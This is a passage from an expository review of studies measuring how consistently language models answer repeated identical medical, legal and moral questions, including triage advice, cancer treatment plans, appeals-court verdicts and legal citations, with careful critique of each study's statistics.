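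A second report on the same 35,190 requests, *Repeatability, reproducibility and diagnostic accuracy of a commercial large language model (ChatGPT)*, gives the same figures for repeatability and reproducibility but an accuracy of 61.4%. A revised answer key would explain the difference, since the consistency figures do not depend on a key. Franc and colleagues also cite 14%, 4.1% and 61.4% for the emergency-department test. This looks like a mistake, because those are the second report's figures for the disaster test.

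### Five formulas for chest pain

In *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, Heston and Lewis (2024) tested ChatGPT-4 in September 2023 on three files of 10,000 simulated patients each. The first file contained the seven yes-or-no items of the TIMI score, a standard tool that adds one point for each risk factor. The second contained the five items of the HEART score, a similar tool. The researchers uploaded each file in five fresh sessions and asked for a risk score for every patient.

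In each session, ChatGPT produced a formula with a weight for every item and applied it to the whole file, rather than considering the patients one at a time. The study therefore compares five formulas per file, and its 10,000 patients are not independent tests of consistency.

One session's formula could give the same patient twice the score that another's did. For example, a patient has a TIMI score of 3 if they have had repeated severe angina (chest pain from the heart) in the past day, changes on the ECG and a blood test that indicates heart damage, but none of the other four risk factors. For this patient, the five formulas give 2.10, 2.45, 2.45, 3.50 and 4.20 before rounding. Recent aspirin use raised the score in four sessions and lowered it in the fifth.

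Across all patients, ChatGPT's scores had a correlation of 0.898 with TIMI and 0.928 with HEART, but they differed from TIMI in 45% of cases and from HEART in 48%. Correlation can be high even when many individual scores differ, because it only requires the two sets of scores to rise and fall together. These percentages measure how often ChatGPT disagreed with the standard tools, not how often its scores changed between sessions.

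The third file better illustrates inconsistency between runs. It listed 44 facts from each patient's history and physical examination, with no test results, and ChatGPT also had to name the most likely diagnosis. Heston and Lewis sorted the diagnoses into five categories, such as heart or lung problems. All five sessions gave the same category for only 5% of patients. At least three gave the same category for 56%, compared with about 29% if ChatGPT had picked categories at random. At least two matched for more than 99% of patients, but random picks would have produced 96%.

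The task itself may have been part of the problem. ChatGPT at first gave many of the 44 items a default weight for "convenience" or "brevity", so the researchers told it to assess each one separately. The resulting weights still look arbitrary. A previous heart attack counted for more than being married in only one of the five formulas, the same in three, and less in one. A doctor who described a single patient might have received more sensible and perhaps more consistent answers.

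### Steady averages and changing diagnoses

A model's average accuracy can stay almost the same from run to run while its answers about individual patients change. In *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems*, Bridges, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a set of 201 diagnostic cases, most of them from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, through ChatGPT-4 five times. They prompted the model to imagine two experts discussing the patient and then list possible diagnoses in order of likelihood.

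In every run, the correct diagnosis appeared in the top ten in 69% to 72% of cases, but its position on the list was much less stable. In each later run, it had the same rank as in the first run in only 79 to 83 of the 201 cases. It moved up in 51 to 64 cases and down in 56 to 67. These changes nearly cancelled out, which kept the average steady. Some ranks changed by almost 50 places, probably because the correct diagnosis was on one list and missing from the other.

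These reruns also cast doubt on the study's conclusion that a panel of two imaginary experts worked best. Bridges and colleagues compared panels of two to ten, and the two-expert prompt put the correct diagnosis in the top ten in 72% of cases. Panels of three, four, seven and eight scored between 69% and 71%. Repeated runs of the two-expert prompt covered that same range, so its lead over those panels could easily be chance.

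*Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* (2026), a study of how doctors prepare to discuss the cost of knee replacements, also cautions that similar averages across runs do not establish that individual answers were consistent. In this study, three runs had similar overall scores and differed little in their individual classifications, with any two runs agreeing on 95.1% to 96.6% of 408 classifications.

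### Exam questions

Multiple-choice exams let researchers compare consistency and accuracy on many questions at once. Nagamori and colleagues tested the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and three styles of Microsoft's Bing chatbot on Japan's 2023 licensing exam for dietitians. To measure consistency, they asked 30 of the questions ten times each.

| Chatbot | Correct answers on the exam | Average entropy (maximum 2.32) |
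|---|---|---|
| Bing Precise | 66.2% | 0.84 |
| Bing Creative | 61.4% | 0.67 |
| Bing Balanced | 43.3% | 1.33 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 42.8% | 0.68 |

ChatGPT was the least accurate of the four chatbots but almost as consistent as the most consistent one. Bing Precise was the most accurate and passed the exam, which requires a score of 60%, but it answered only 10% of the repeated questions correctly in all ten runs. A student who asked it the same question twice could have received different answers.

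Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, ran models ten times on each of two much larger sets of questions, MedQA (medical exam questions) and MMLU-Redux (a test of general knowledge). They counted answers to a question as consistent if at least nine of the ten runs chose the same option. Small downloadable models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), typically met this standard on 50% to 80% of questions at low temperatures. Models with 50 to 80 billion parameters were much more consistent.

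On general-knowledge questions, consistency was a more useful sign of accuracy for the small model Llama 3 8B Instruct than for the larger Llama 3.3 70B. At a temperature of 1, the small model answered half of the questions consistently and was right on 86% of those, compared with 62% of its answers overall. The larger model answered 94% of the questions consistently and was right on 83% of those, only slightly above its overall accuracy of about 81%. Its consistency added little information because it answered nearly every question consistently, including many it got wrong.

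Temperature affected the small model's consistency far more than its accuracy. Raising it from 0.3 to 1 cut the share of consistently answered questions from 79% to 50%, while accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 61.6%. The researchers limited most replies to three tokens, so these models had to answer almost immediately. A chatbot that writes out its reasoning has many more points at which that reasoning can vary before it answers.

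### Whether to see a doctor

Newer models have not become steadily more consistent. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2, on 45 cases that real people had described in an online community when they were unsure whether to seek care. Each model assessed each case ten times at the default temperature of 1, choosing between emergency care, a non-urgent visit to a doctor and self-care. Two physicians had agreed on the correct answers.

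Kappa ranged from 0.65 to 0.97, with no clear trend over time. GPT-4.5 Preview scored highest. On every case, it was either right in all ten runs or wrong in all ten. Models in the GPT-5 family were less consistent when they reasoned before answering. Kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.65 for GPT-5, from 0.89 to 0.69 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.93 to 0.85 for GPT-5.2.

High consistency did not go together with high accuracy:

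| Model | Kappa | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.67 | 44% |
| o1-mini | 0.69 | 74% |
| o4-mini-high | 0.70 | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 0.85 | 52% |

GPT-5.2 with reasoning was wrong in 217 of its 450 runs, and in 216 of those it recommended more urgent care than the person needed. Much of its consistency therefore came from repeating the same cautious mistake. The older o4-mini-high varied between right and wrong answers on 20 of the 45 cases, but it was right more often than GPT-5.2 because it recommended self-care more readily.

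Combining a model's answers from repeated runs can improve accuracy, depending on the method. Taking each model's most common recommendation lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 percentage points, since a majority vote cannot correct an error that the model makes in most runs. Taking the least urgent of the ten recommendations raised accuracy by 4 points, because most errors were recommendations for more urgent care than needed.

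Using the least urgent answer from ten runs could be dangerous in an emergency, because one wrong answer would override nine correct ones. The 45 cases included only two emergencies, too few to measure the risk. GPT-5 with reasoning recognised them in 17 of 20 runs, so the least-urgent rule would have given the wrong advice on at least one of them.

Scores for written answers can vary just as much. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* (2026) gave several models the same 54 cases three times each and scored the answers out of 15. GPT-5.1's scores for the same case had an average standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.69 points, compared with 1.36 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.03 to 1.13 for the other models. In one case, its scores differed by 11 points. The study set 1.5 points as the smallest clinically important difference, and only GPT-5.1's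 average spread exceeded it. GPT-5.1's average score was in the middle of the group and did not reveal this inconsistency.

### Hospital decisions without a correct answer

Many medical decisions have no answer key. Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, wrote four short cases about hospital patients that guidelines do not settle and on which doctors are known to differ. The decisions were whether to:

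- give a blood transfusion to a man with heart failure whose haemoglobin had dropped just below the usual threshold;
- restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer;
- send a man with pneumonia home despite a slightly worse kidney test;
- give a woman at high risk of clots a substitute blood thinner around the time of a procedure.

Between 24 March and 8 April 2025, the researchers put each case to six systems in five fresh sessions, using the systems' public websites. Five were general chatbots: GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The sixth, OpenEvidence, is a specialised medical system. Every session began with the same instruction to act as an expert hospital doctor, and the researchers asked no follow-up questions.

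The lowest modal share was 0.60, the minimum possible with five runs and two possible answers. This 3-to-2 split occurred in 6 of the 24 combinations of system and case. Another 6 split 4 to 1, and 12 were unanimous. Across all combinations, two runs of the same system on the same case agreed 75% of the time.

OpenEvidence was the only system that gave the same answer every time in all four cases, and Grok 3 was the only one whose answers varied in every case. But a system that gave the minority answer 10% of the time in every case would still have about a 12% chance of matching OpenEvidence's consistency.

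#### The woman with the bleeding ulcer

In the blood-thinner case, a 72-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can allow clots to form in the heart and cause a stroke. She takes apixaban to prevent clots and has had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief stroke-like episode. She came to hospital with a bleeding ulcer, and doctors sealed the vessel with heat. On the second day she feels better, shows no signs of bleeding and wants to go home. The chatbots had to say whether they would restart the blood thinner before she left.

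| System | Restart before discharge | Do not restart yet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 | 1 |
| o1 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 1 |
| OpenEvidence | 5 | 0 |
| All runs | 17 | 13 |

If she restarts apixaban at once, the ulcer may bleed again before it has healed, but if she waits, she has less protection against a stroke. The answers in favour of restarting emphasised that doctors had stopped the bleeding, while those in favour of waiting emphasised the time an ulcer needs to heal.

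A doctor who asked o1 could therefore have received either recommendation. When o1 advised against restarting, it suggested stopping the full dose for a week, possibly with a low preventive dose in the meantime, and keeping her in hospital longer if possible. Random word selection could have affected her medication, her risk of stroke and when she went home. The answer would not have alerted the doctor, because none of the systems explicitly said that the case was uncertain.

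The yes-or-no count also leaves out some differences. The systems that mostly advised waiting suggested delays ranging from 4 to 14 days, but all of these answers counted as agreement. Landon and colleagues treated "I would definitely" and "I would lean toward" as the same recommendation. The count therefore makes a change from a weak yes to a weak no look larger than it is, although the patient would still receive a different treatment.

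#### A consistent mistake on a judgement question

A judgement question has no single correct verdict, but the reasoning behind a verdict can still contain errors. In the pneumonia case, the patient's level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, had risen slightly. Gemini 2.0 Flash consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury, but it received a perfect consistency score because it advised against sending him home in all five runs. That advice was defensible, and o1 also gave it every time.

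Landon and colleagues suggest that the systems they tested varied more than those in earlier studies because the cases had several justifiable answers. Their study did not include settled questions for comparison, so it cannot test this explanation. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* (2026) compared settled and unsettled questions about bone stress injuries, such as stress fractures. On a scale from 1 to 3, the average consistency score was 2.03 for questions on which experts had reached no consensus and 2.30 for those with partial or full consensus. The median was 2 in all three groups, and the study reports no difference between them. Expert disagreement may make chatbots less consistent, but the effect in that study was small at most.

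### Treatment for 107 cancer patients

Jo and colleagues used real cases and gave the chatbots more information. Each case summary included scan reports, blood results and any available biopsy findings, all from documents the hospital had prepared before its specialist team met. The chatbots chose among surgery, chemotherapy, radiation therapy, active surveillance and further evaluation, and the researchers compared their answers with the team's decision.

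| Model | Later answers that differed from the first | Fleiss kappa | First answer matched the team | Most common answer matched the team | Average match over four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 0.737 | 67.3% | 74.5% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 0.535 | 68.2% | 68.0% | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0% | 0.572 | 48.6% | 66.3% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 30.2% | 0.430 | 72.9% | 69.3% | 64.3% |

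Gemini 3 Pro was the most consistent model by every measure. It also agreed most with the hospital team when the researchers used each model's most common answers or averaged agreement over four runs. When they used only first answers, Gemini ranked third and GPT-4o, the least consistent model, ranked first.

Asking each question only once would have given a misleading comparison of GPT-4o and Claude. In the first run, GPT-4o matched the team more often than Claude did, by 24 percentage points. That lead disappeared when the researchers repeated the questions. In the other three runs, GPT-4o matched the team about 61% of the time on average and Claude about 63%.

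That change is surprisingly large. Claude's total in the first run was about 14 points below the average of the others, but if chance had acted separately on each case, it would usually have moved the total for one run by only three or four points. Something that affected many cases at once, such as a change to the service, might explain the difference, but the researchers did not record the exact dates of their queries.

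#### Why agreement with the team is hard to interpret

The team recommended chemotherapy for 77 of the 107 patients, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have matched the team 72% of the time. When only first answers were counted, GPT-4o was the only model to beat that figure, by about one percentage point. When each model's most common answer was counted, only Gemini beat it, by two to three points, and Gemini's average over four runs was barely above 72%. The models were worse at identifying candidates for surgery, where a wrong recommendation could have the gravest consequences. On a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms, they reached 0.40 to 0.52 for surgery and 0.62 to 0.84 for chemotherapy.

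Some apparent disagreements may also have been minor. The researchers classified each plan by its first step, so "chemotherapy, then surgery" counted as chemotherapy and "surgery now" counted as surgery. A chatbot that switched between these plans would count as inconsistent about the immediate treatment, even though both plans included an operation and had the same long-term goal.

The models' answers were compared with the team's decision, which was not necessarily the only correct choice. In 17 cases, all four models' first answers differed from it. None of these cases were among the 31 patients whose tumours surgeons could not remove, who had fewer options. Complete disagreement was more common in pancreatic cancer and in patients whose cancer had returned or who were already in treatment. It was also more common when the team itself had low confidence, but that result rests on only seven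 patients.

The explanations did not help identify weak recommendations. The researchers examined a few cases closely and found that the reasoning was fluent and used appropriate clinical language whether or not the recommendation matched the team's. They advise doctors to check each stated fact against the original reports.

Another study of cancer treatment, *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (2026), found a similar amount of variation. All three runs agreed in 61 of 90 combinations of a patient case and a treatment guideline (67.8%). The answers varied more for colorectal cancer than for pancreatic cancer, and more when the analysis involved several guideline systems.

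### Few runs and unknown settings

In most studies of medical advice, researchers still ask each question only once. Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, reviewed 31 studies of chatbots in the meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment. Only 9 repeated identical questions, and 3 fully reported settings such as temperature. Only 4 systematically separated minor disagreements from clinically important ones. In the others, a small difference in dose could count the same as the wrong type of treatment.

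The reviewed studies that repeated questions had very different results. In one, only 32% of ChatGPT's responses about 362 breast cancer patients were fully consistent. In another, on head and neck cancer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time. The two studies used different patients and questions as well as different models, so they don't show which model was more reliable. Jo and colleagues gave their models the same cases, and a later Claude model was far from perfectly consistent.

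Some studies repeat each question only once, and a few measure the consistency of a grade instead of the advice. In *ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome*, Abdessater, Sawaya and colleagues (2026) put 16 questions about a rare disorder of the penis to GPT-4.1, then asked them again a few days later. Urologists graded each answer on a four-point scale of accuracy. They reported that the grade stayed the same for 14 of the 16 questions. Two answers could recommend different treatments and still receive the same grade, so this figure is weak evidence of whether a patient would have received the same advice both times.

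The reported figure also conflicts with the study's own results. The number of answers with the top grade rose from 7 to 10, so at least three of the 16 answers must have changed grade, and at most 13 can have stayed the same.

The length of the cases may also matter. Landon and colleagues deliberately kept their questions to a few sentences, as a busy doctor might, and acknowledge that more detail could reduce the variation. Doctors can also add information or ask the chatbot to reconsider. Repeating a fixed question cannot show whether this would make the answers more or less consistent.

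Researchers who use consumer websites see what an ordinary user would see, but they cannot control or fully describe what they are testing. When Jo and colleagues used GPT-5.2, OpenAI's software sent each question to either a fast version or one that reasons for longer, and did not show which had answered. Two seemingly identical runs may therefore have used different versions of the model.

Models also change faster than researchers can publish. Abdessater and colleagues collected chatbot answers in late 2025 and published them in November 2026. Landon and colleagues' results describe the chatbots of spring 2025. Suzuki's October 2026 test included newer models, but those models checked documents about glucose meters rather than advising on a patient's treatment.

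A study that doesn't repeat its questions at the start may be unable to do so later. In *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension* (2026), researchers submitted each case about high blood pressure once, in February 2026. They considered repeating the questions months later, while revising the paper, but decided against it. The companies might have updated the models by then, and the researchers could not have told the effect of an update from the variation between runs.

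## Identical legal questions repeated

A court has to name a winner, so researchers can turn a legal dispute into a question with two possible answers and count how often a chatbot gives each one. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme did this with 500 disputes, including the Colorado case. Each came from a decision of a US federal court of appeals, one level below the Supreme Court, where three judges usually hear a case together. The researchers left out unanimous decisions and lawsuits that depended on the law of a single state. They also left out very short decisions, which tend to rest on simple procedural points, and very long ones, which are hard to summarise.

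OpenAI's reasoning model o1 then condensed each decision into five paragraphs, with three on the facts and one on the best arguments for each side. It was instructed to present both sides with equal strength and not to hint at who had won. It also changed the names of people and companies, because the original decisions were almost certainly in the models' training data and the models might have reproduced the outcome. The questions averaged 665 words, and each ended with an instruction to think step by step about which party should prevail.

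Each model produced 10,000 legal analyses, 20 per question, at temperature zero. After each analysis, the model was asked in a second request to name the winner.

| Model | Questions with conflicting verdicts | Share of the 500 questions | Runs that sided with the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

All three models were self-consistent on only 160 of the 500 questions. The questions that produced inconsistent verdicts differed largely from model to model, and the correlations between the models' stability scores were only 0.12 to 0.18. But 24 questions produced inconsistent verdicts from every model, compared with the 11 or 12 expected by chance if the models were unrelated. Ten of the 24 were criminal cases, which make up a large part of these courts' work.

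However, some questions seem to be harder for every model. Only 6 of Claude's 53 unstable questions were stable for both of the other models. If instability in one model were unrelated to instability in the others, the number would have been about 15.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also put 50 of the questions to o1, which gave conflicting verdicts on 14 of them (28%, with a margin of error of 12 points). Because o1 always runs at a temperature of 1, its answers would be expected to vary more than GPT-4o's at zero, but they varied less. If the two models were equally unstable, a gap this large would occur about 4% of the time. The researchers suggest that o1's longer reasoning may make its conclusions more consistent. The model had also written the summaries, which may have made its answers more consistent too.

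### Sound reasoning on both sides

Two opposite analyses of the Colorado case can both be legally sound because the question contains material to support either answer. The outcome depends on whether the restriction went too far, a test that comes from *Central Hudson*, a 1980 Supreme Court case on commercial speech.

The points given in favour of the state were that the Constitution gives no general right to government information, that the people in the records had been charged but not convicted, and that advertisers might exploit them. The points given in favour of the lawyers and the recovery programme's director were that earlier cases protect lawyers' advertising, that criminal proceedings have traditionally been open, and that people facing charges may benefit from hearing early about legal help and treatment.

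The test does not set how much weight privacy should have against those benefits, so a lawyer who read an answer for only one side might have found no mistake. The evidence that opposing answers are generally sound is fairly weak, though, because the paper mentions only one expert and does not report how many pairs of answers this person compared.

### What the percentages depend on

These figures come from unusually hard questions, and the study included no unanimous decisions for comparison. It therefore cannot show how often the same models would change their verdicts on a routine dispute.

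The summaries may also have affected the results. The models' verdicts matched each other in 70% to 79% of comparisons but matched the courts' only about half the time. As one explanation, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that a five-paragraph summary may favour one side, whereas the judges had the full record. Some unanimous verdicts could then reflect the summary more than the law. The instruction to give both sides equal strength could have had the opposite effect, making one-sided disputes look close and increasing the number of conflicting verdicts. The study cannot separate these effects. Similar training could also explain why the models' verdicts matched.

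The researchers report that GPT-4o and Claude agreed with the courts slightly more often than chance and Gemini slightly less often. Their margin of error of about one percentage point is correct only if the 10,000 answers are independent. The answers are far from independent because each question was run 20 times, and most of those runs repeat the same verdict. For 500 independent questions, the margin would be about four points, and none of the three results would be clearly different from chance.

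The share of unstable questions can also be mistaken for the chance of receiving conflicting advice. Two people who asked a question with a 19–1 split would get opposite answers only 10% of the time. With a 10–10 split, they would do so 53% of the time. These two extremes set limits on how often two runs disagreed across all 500 questions:

| Model | If every unstable question split 19–1 | If every unstable question split 10–10 |
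|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 1% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 5% | 27% |

The true figures for GPT-4o and Gemini are probably well below the upper limits, because nearly all the answers agreed on a disproportionate number of their unstable questions. Claude changed its verdict on far fewer questions, but those did not show the same pattern.

### Everyday questions and misdescribed law

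Most people who ask a chatbot about the law have a more ordinary problem, such as a landlord who has not returned a deposit. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 problems about housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic from a legal-advice forum on Reddit. They rewrote each one as a short neutral question and set it in Los Angeles, London and Sydney.

The researchers tested the same versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used, also at temperature zero. Each model had to answer the question, cite a specific legal provision and summarise it. The researchers ran each of the 900 combinations of problem, city and model ten times.

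For each combination, the researchers picked the reply that appeared most often in exactly the same words. Two lawyers then divided these replies between them, looked up the cited provisions and checked the summaries. They found errors in 54% of the replies and serious errors in 36%. The share of replies with any error was 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney.

The models invented an entire law in only 0.5% of replies. More often, they cited a real law but gave a section that does not exist or a summary that does not match it. One question concerned a defendant in Sydney who was thinking of fleeing before the final court date. A reply cited a section as letting a court issue an arrest warrant, but that section lets an offender challenge the loss of parole in the Supreme Court.

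Error rates tended to be higher when fewer of the ten runs matched the most common reply. The rank correlation between agreement and error rate was −0.89 for all errors and −0.94 for serious ones, where −1 would mean that the error rate fell with every increase in agreement. For GPT-4o alone, the correlations were weaker (−0.60 and −0.62) and could be due to chance.

These correlations appear to be based on the average error rate at each level of agreement, from one matching run to ten, rather than on the 900 individual replies. Averaging hides much of the variation between replies, so agreement is probably a much weaker guide to whether a single reply is right than the correlations make it look.

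The measure of agreement also compares exact wording, so some low scores may reflect rephrasing rather than changes in the law described.

Choosing the most common reply did not remove the errors. The lawyers checked 32 replies that cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, a state law, and found none fully accurate. The models did better on Australia's Fair Work Act, a national law, with errors in 39% of 33 replies. Curran and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain less about laws that cover fewer people.

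### Two runs on the same court judgments

Lawyers also use models to extract information from documents, which should leave less room for judgement than deciding who ought to win. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) tested extraction rather than advice in *From Judgments to Issues*. They used a version of DeepSeek V3 to list the legal issues Italian tax courts had decided and the laws and cases cited on each issue. They ran it twice on the same 50 judgments, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed.

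The first run listed 78 issues and the second 83, but a tax-law expert who compared the lists found only 63 in common. The study measures agreement with a score called F1, which here is twice the number of shared items divided by the total number of items in both lists. For the issues, this gives 126 / 161, or 78%. For the legal references within the shared issues, the F1 score was 73%. On 7 of the 63 shared issues, the two runs had no references in common.

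Two human experts who extracted the same kinds of information from 20 of the judgments agreed more closely, at 88% for issues and 97% for references. The model agreed with the experts about as closely as it agreed with itself, at 73% to 84% for issues and about 74% for references. Piccioli and colleagues conclude that much of the gap between the model and the experts came from random variation rather than from a stable difference in how they read the judgments.

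The comparison probably understates the finished system's consistency. The researchers compared the runs before filtering out references that don't appear in the original judgment, and these made-up references tend to differ between runs. Some references also differed because the two runs had described the same issue slightly differently. Still, a lawyer who used the raw lists to look for precedents could have found different cases depending on the run.

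### A judge's 30 queries

Kevin Newsom, a US federal judge, has run a small repetition test for a court opinion. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal court of appeals, considered the sentence of a man who had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery. Sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone, and the court had to decide whether pointing a gun counted. It upheld the longer sentence because its earlier decisions required it to. Newsom agreed with the result but wrote separately that those decisions had misread the ordinary meaning of the phrase.

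Dictionaries define "physically" and "restrained" but not the whole phrase, so Newsom asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?" ChatGPT's answer referred to physical force or a device, such as handcuffs. Claude's was similar, but when Newsom repeated the question, the wording and examples changed. He later realised that he had repeated it in the same conversation, so the first answer might have influenced the second.

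For a better test, Newsom used the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and asked each the question ten times, in a new chat every time. All 30 answers are in an appendix to the opinion. Their length and examples varied, but Newsom found that they shared a "common core", the idea that physical restraint requires tangible force, applied through bodily contact or some object. Gemini began all ten of its answers with the same sentence.

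Newsom concluded that the variation was a reason to have more confidence in the models. He reasoned that if someone asked millions of people what the phrase meant, their answers would also differ in detail but share a core, and that core would be the ordinary meaning. He thought chatbots could be a useful additional source, but did not propose replacing dictionaries with them.

#### Why the variation may matter more than it seems

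The 30 queries showed that the models defined the phrase consistently, but not that they would decide the case consistently. Newsom acknowledged that the queries asked only for a definition, whereas other researchers had asked models to apply a term to the facts. On the Colorado question in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, the models gave different answers about whether the law met the legal test, even though they had the same test in every run.

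Claude listed blocking someone's path as an example of physical restraint in 4 of its 10 answers. Judge Robin Rosenbaum's separate opinion in *Deleon* cites a First Circuit decision that upheld a longer sentence for a robbery in which the robbers pointed guns, told people not to move and blocked one victim's path. A judge in a similar case might have found support for a longer sentence in some of Claude's answers but not others.

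The comparison with a survey also has a weakness, because 30 runs of three models are not equivalent to asking 30 English speakers. The answers vary partly because of the models' temperature setting, so lowering it would make them more alike even if the way people speak stayed the same.

Later evidence suggests that models can vary much less than people do. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable, a standard that appears throughout the law. The spread of answers differed significantly between people and models on 20 of the questions, which the study attributes to a lack of variability in the models. A consistent answer from a chatbot could therefore hide disagreement among ordinary speakers.

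Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) object in *Prompting from the bench* that a model that defines a phrase convincingly may be drawing on dictionaries and online discussions of language rather than on how people use the phrase. They also found that small changes in the format of questions about ordinary meaning could reverse a model's conclusion. Repeating the same question would not reveal this sensitivity to format.

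### Evidence on newer models

The 500-question test covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. Several newer generations have since replaced these models, so current chatbots may have different error rates. No one appears to have published a repeat of the test on the models of 2026, and newer studies give only partial evidence of what has changed.

*An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) tested a system that scores texts from 0 to 1 for compliance with the law in Canada and Quebec. The system scored three texts five times each. The text that complied with the law scored between 0.88 and 0.95, and the two that broke it scored between 0 and 0.05. No verdict came close to changing, but these were clear cases. A borderline text would have been a harder test, because a small change in its score could reverse the verdict.

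Verdicts on closer questions can still change at temperature zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which of two chatbot answers was better for 50 prompts, ten times each. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 prompts and varied on the other 10. The same chatbot came out ahead overall in every rerun, so the overall result did not reveal these changes. Choosing the better of two answers is similar to choosing between two sides in a legal dispute, though the prompts were not legal questions.

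The most informative recent legal test uses disputes with a known answer. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid one clause in each of three real contracts. They gave models the rest of the contract and a dispute that the hidden clause would settle, then asked a multiple-choice question about the outcome. They could then check each answer against the clause the parties had written.

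The study ran six models 20 times each, and each run included two of the three disputes. The temperature was zero for models that accept the setting. The answer options appeared in random order, so the repetitions were not strictly identical, and some of the variation may reflect a preference for options in certain positions.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2 | 88% to 97% |
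| Qwen 3.6 | 82% |
| GLM 5.1 | 70% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was therefore perfectly consistent on the main question in all three disputes. This does not show that it is more consistent than Claude 3.5, because a hidden clause can often be guessed from the rest of the contract, whereas the appeals cases given to Claude 3.5 had divided the judges.

The models also repeated a mistake in one dispute. A tea company told its bottle supplier that it expected to need about 110,000 extra bottles. The supplier made them and stored them for months, but the tea company refused to take them. In 84 of 120 runs, the models correctly answered that the supplier could demand payment, but they got it wrong in the other 36.

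In a follow-up question, the models had to say what price the supplier could charge. The hidden clause let the supplier choose between the current price and the cost of the raw materials plus storage. None of the 84 runs gave that answer. In 81, the models chose the price stated in the visible part of the contract, and in the other three they chose a different wrong option. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that the visible price list drew the models towards the stated price. Asking again, or asking another of the six models, would almost always have produced the same mistake.

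## Identical moral questions repeated

An answer to a moral dilemma can't be checked against a text such as a contract, so most studies of moral advice measure which option a model favors and how firmly. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presents an early large survey called MoralChoice. It contains 687 clear scenarios, such as whether a driver should slow down for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones. In one ambiguous scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. Every scenario offers two actions.

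The researchers put the scenarios to 28 models at a temperature of 1. They used three styles of question, which asked the model to pick A or B, repeat the preferred action, or answer yes or no to whether one action was preferable. They presented the two actions in both orders for each style, making six forms. Each model answered every ambiguous scenario ten times per form, for a total of 60 answers, and every clear scenario five times per form.

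To score a scenario, the researchers calculate the share of runs in which the model chose an action under each of the six question forms. They average the six shares to estimate the probability of that action, then calculate the entropy from it. Suppose a model chooses not to help the mother in all ten runs of each of five forms, but in only four of the ten runs of the sixth. The estimated probability is (5 × 1.0 + 0.4) / 6 = 0.90, and the entropy is 0.47 bits. The researchers also calculate the entropy of each form separately and average the six results, which here gives only 0.16 bits. This second figure is lower because most of the variation comes from changing the form of the question, and repeating any one of the first five forms produces none.

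Most models chose the common-sense action in clear scenarios and were uncertain in ambiguous ones. Seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, were more certain in the ambiguous scenarios, where their average entropy was 0.7, equivalent to a split of about 80 to 20. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 tended to prefer the same actions as one another, and all four clearly preferred not to help the mother die. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences gave these models firm leanings that carried over to ambiguous cases.

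The scoring can make a model that refuses to answer look undecided. The researchers left refusals out of the count, but if a model gave no valid answer to a question form, they set the probability for that form to 0.5. A model that refused in all 60 runs would therefore get the maximum entropy of 1 bit, the same as one that chose at random, even though it responded the same way every time. To limit the problem, the researchers instructed models not to begin with phrases such as "I cannot".

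### Sixty medical dilemmas

Newer models answer repeated moral questions more consistently. Mitsuyama and colleagues put 60 dilemmas to five models three times each, covering clinical practice, medical technology, research ethics and public health. The dilemmas have a median length of 18 words. Each describes a proposed action, and answering yes endorses it. The researchers deliberately set no correct answers. They specified a temperature of zero and asked each model to state its confidence from 0 to 1.

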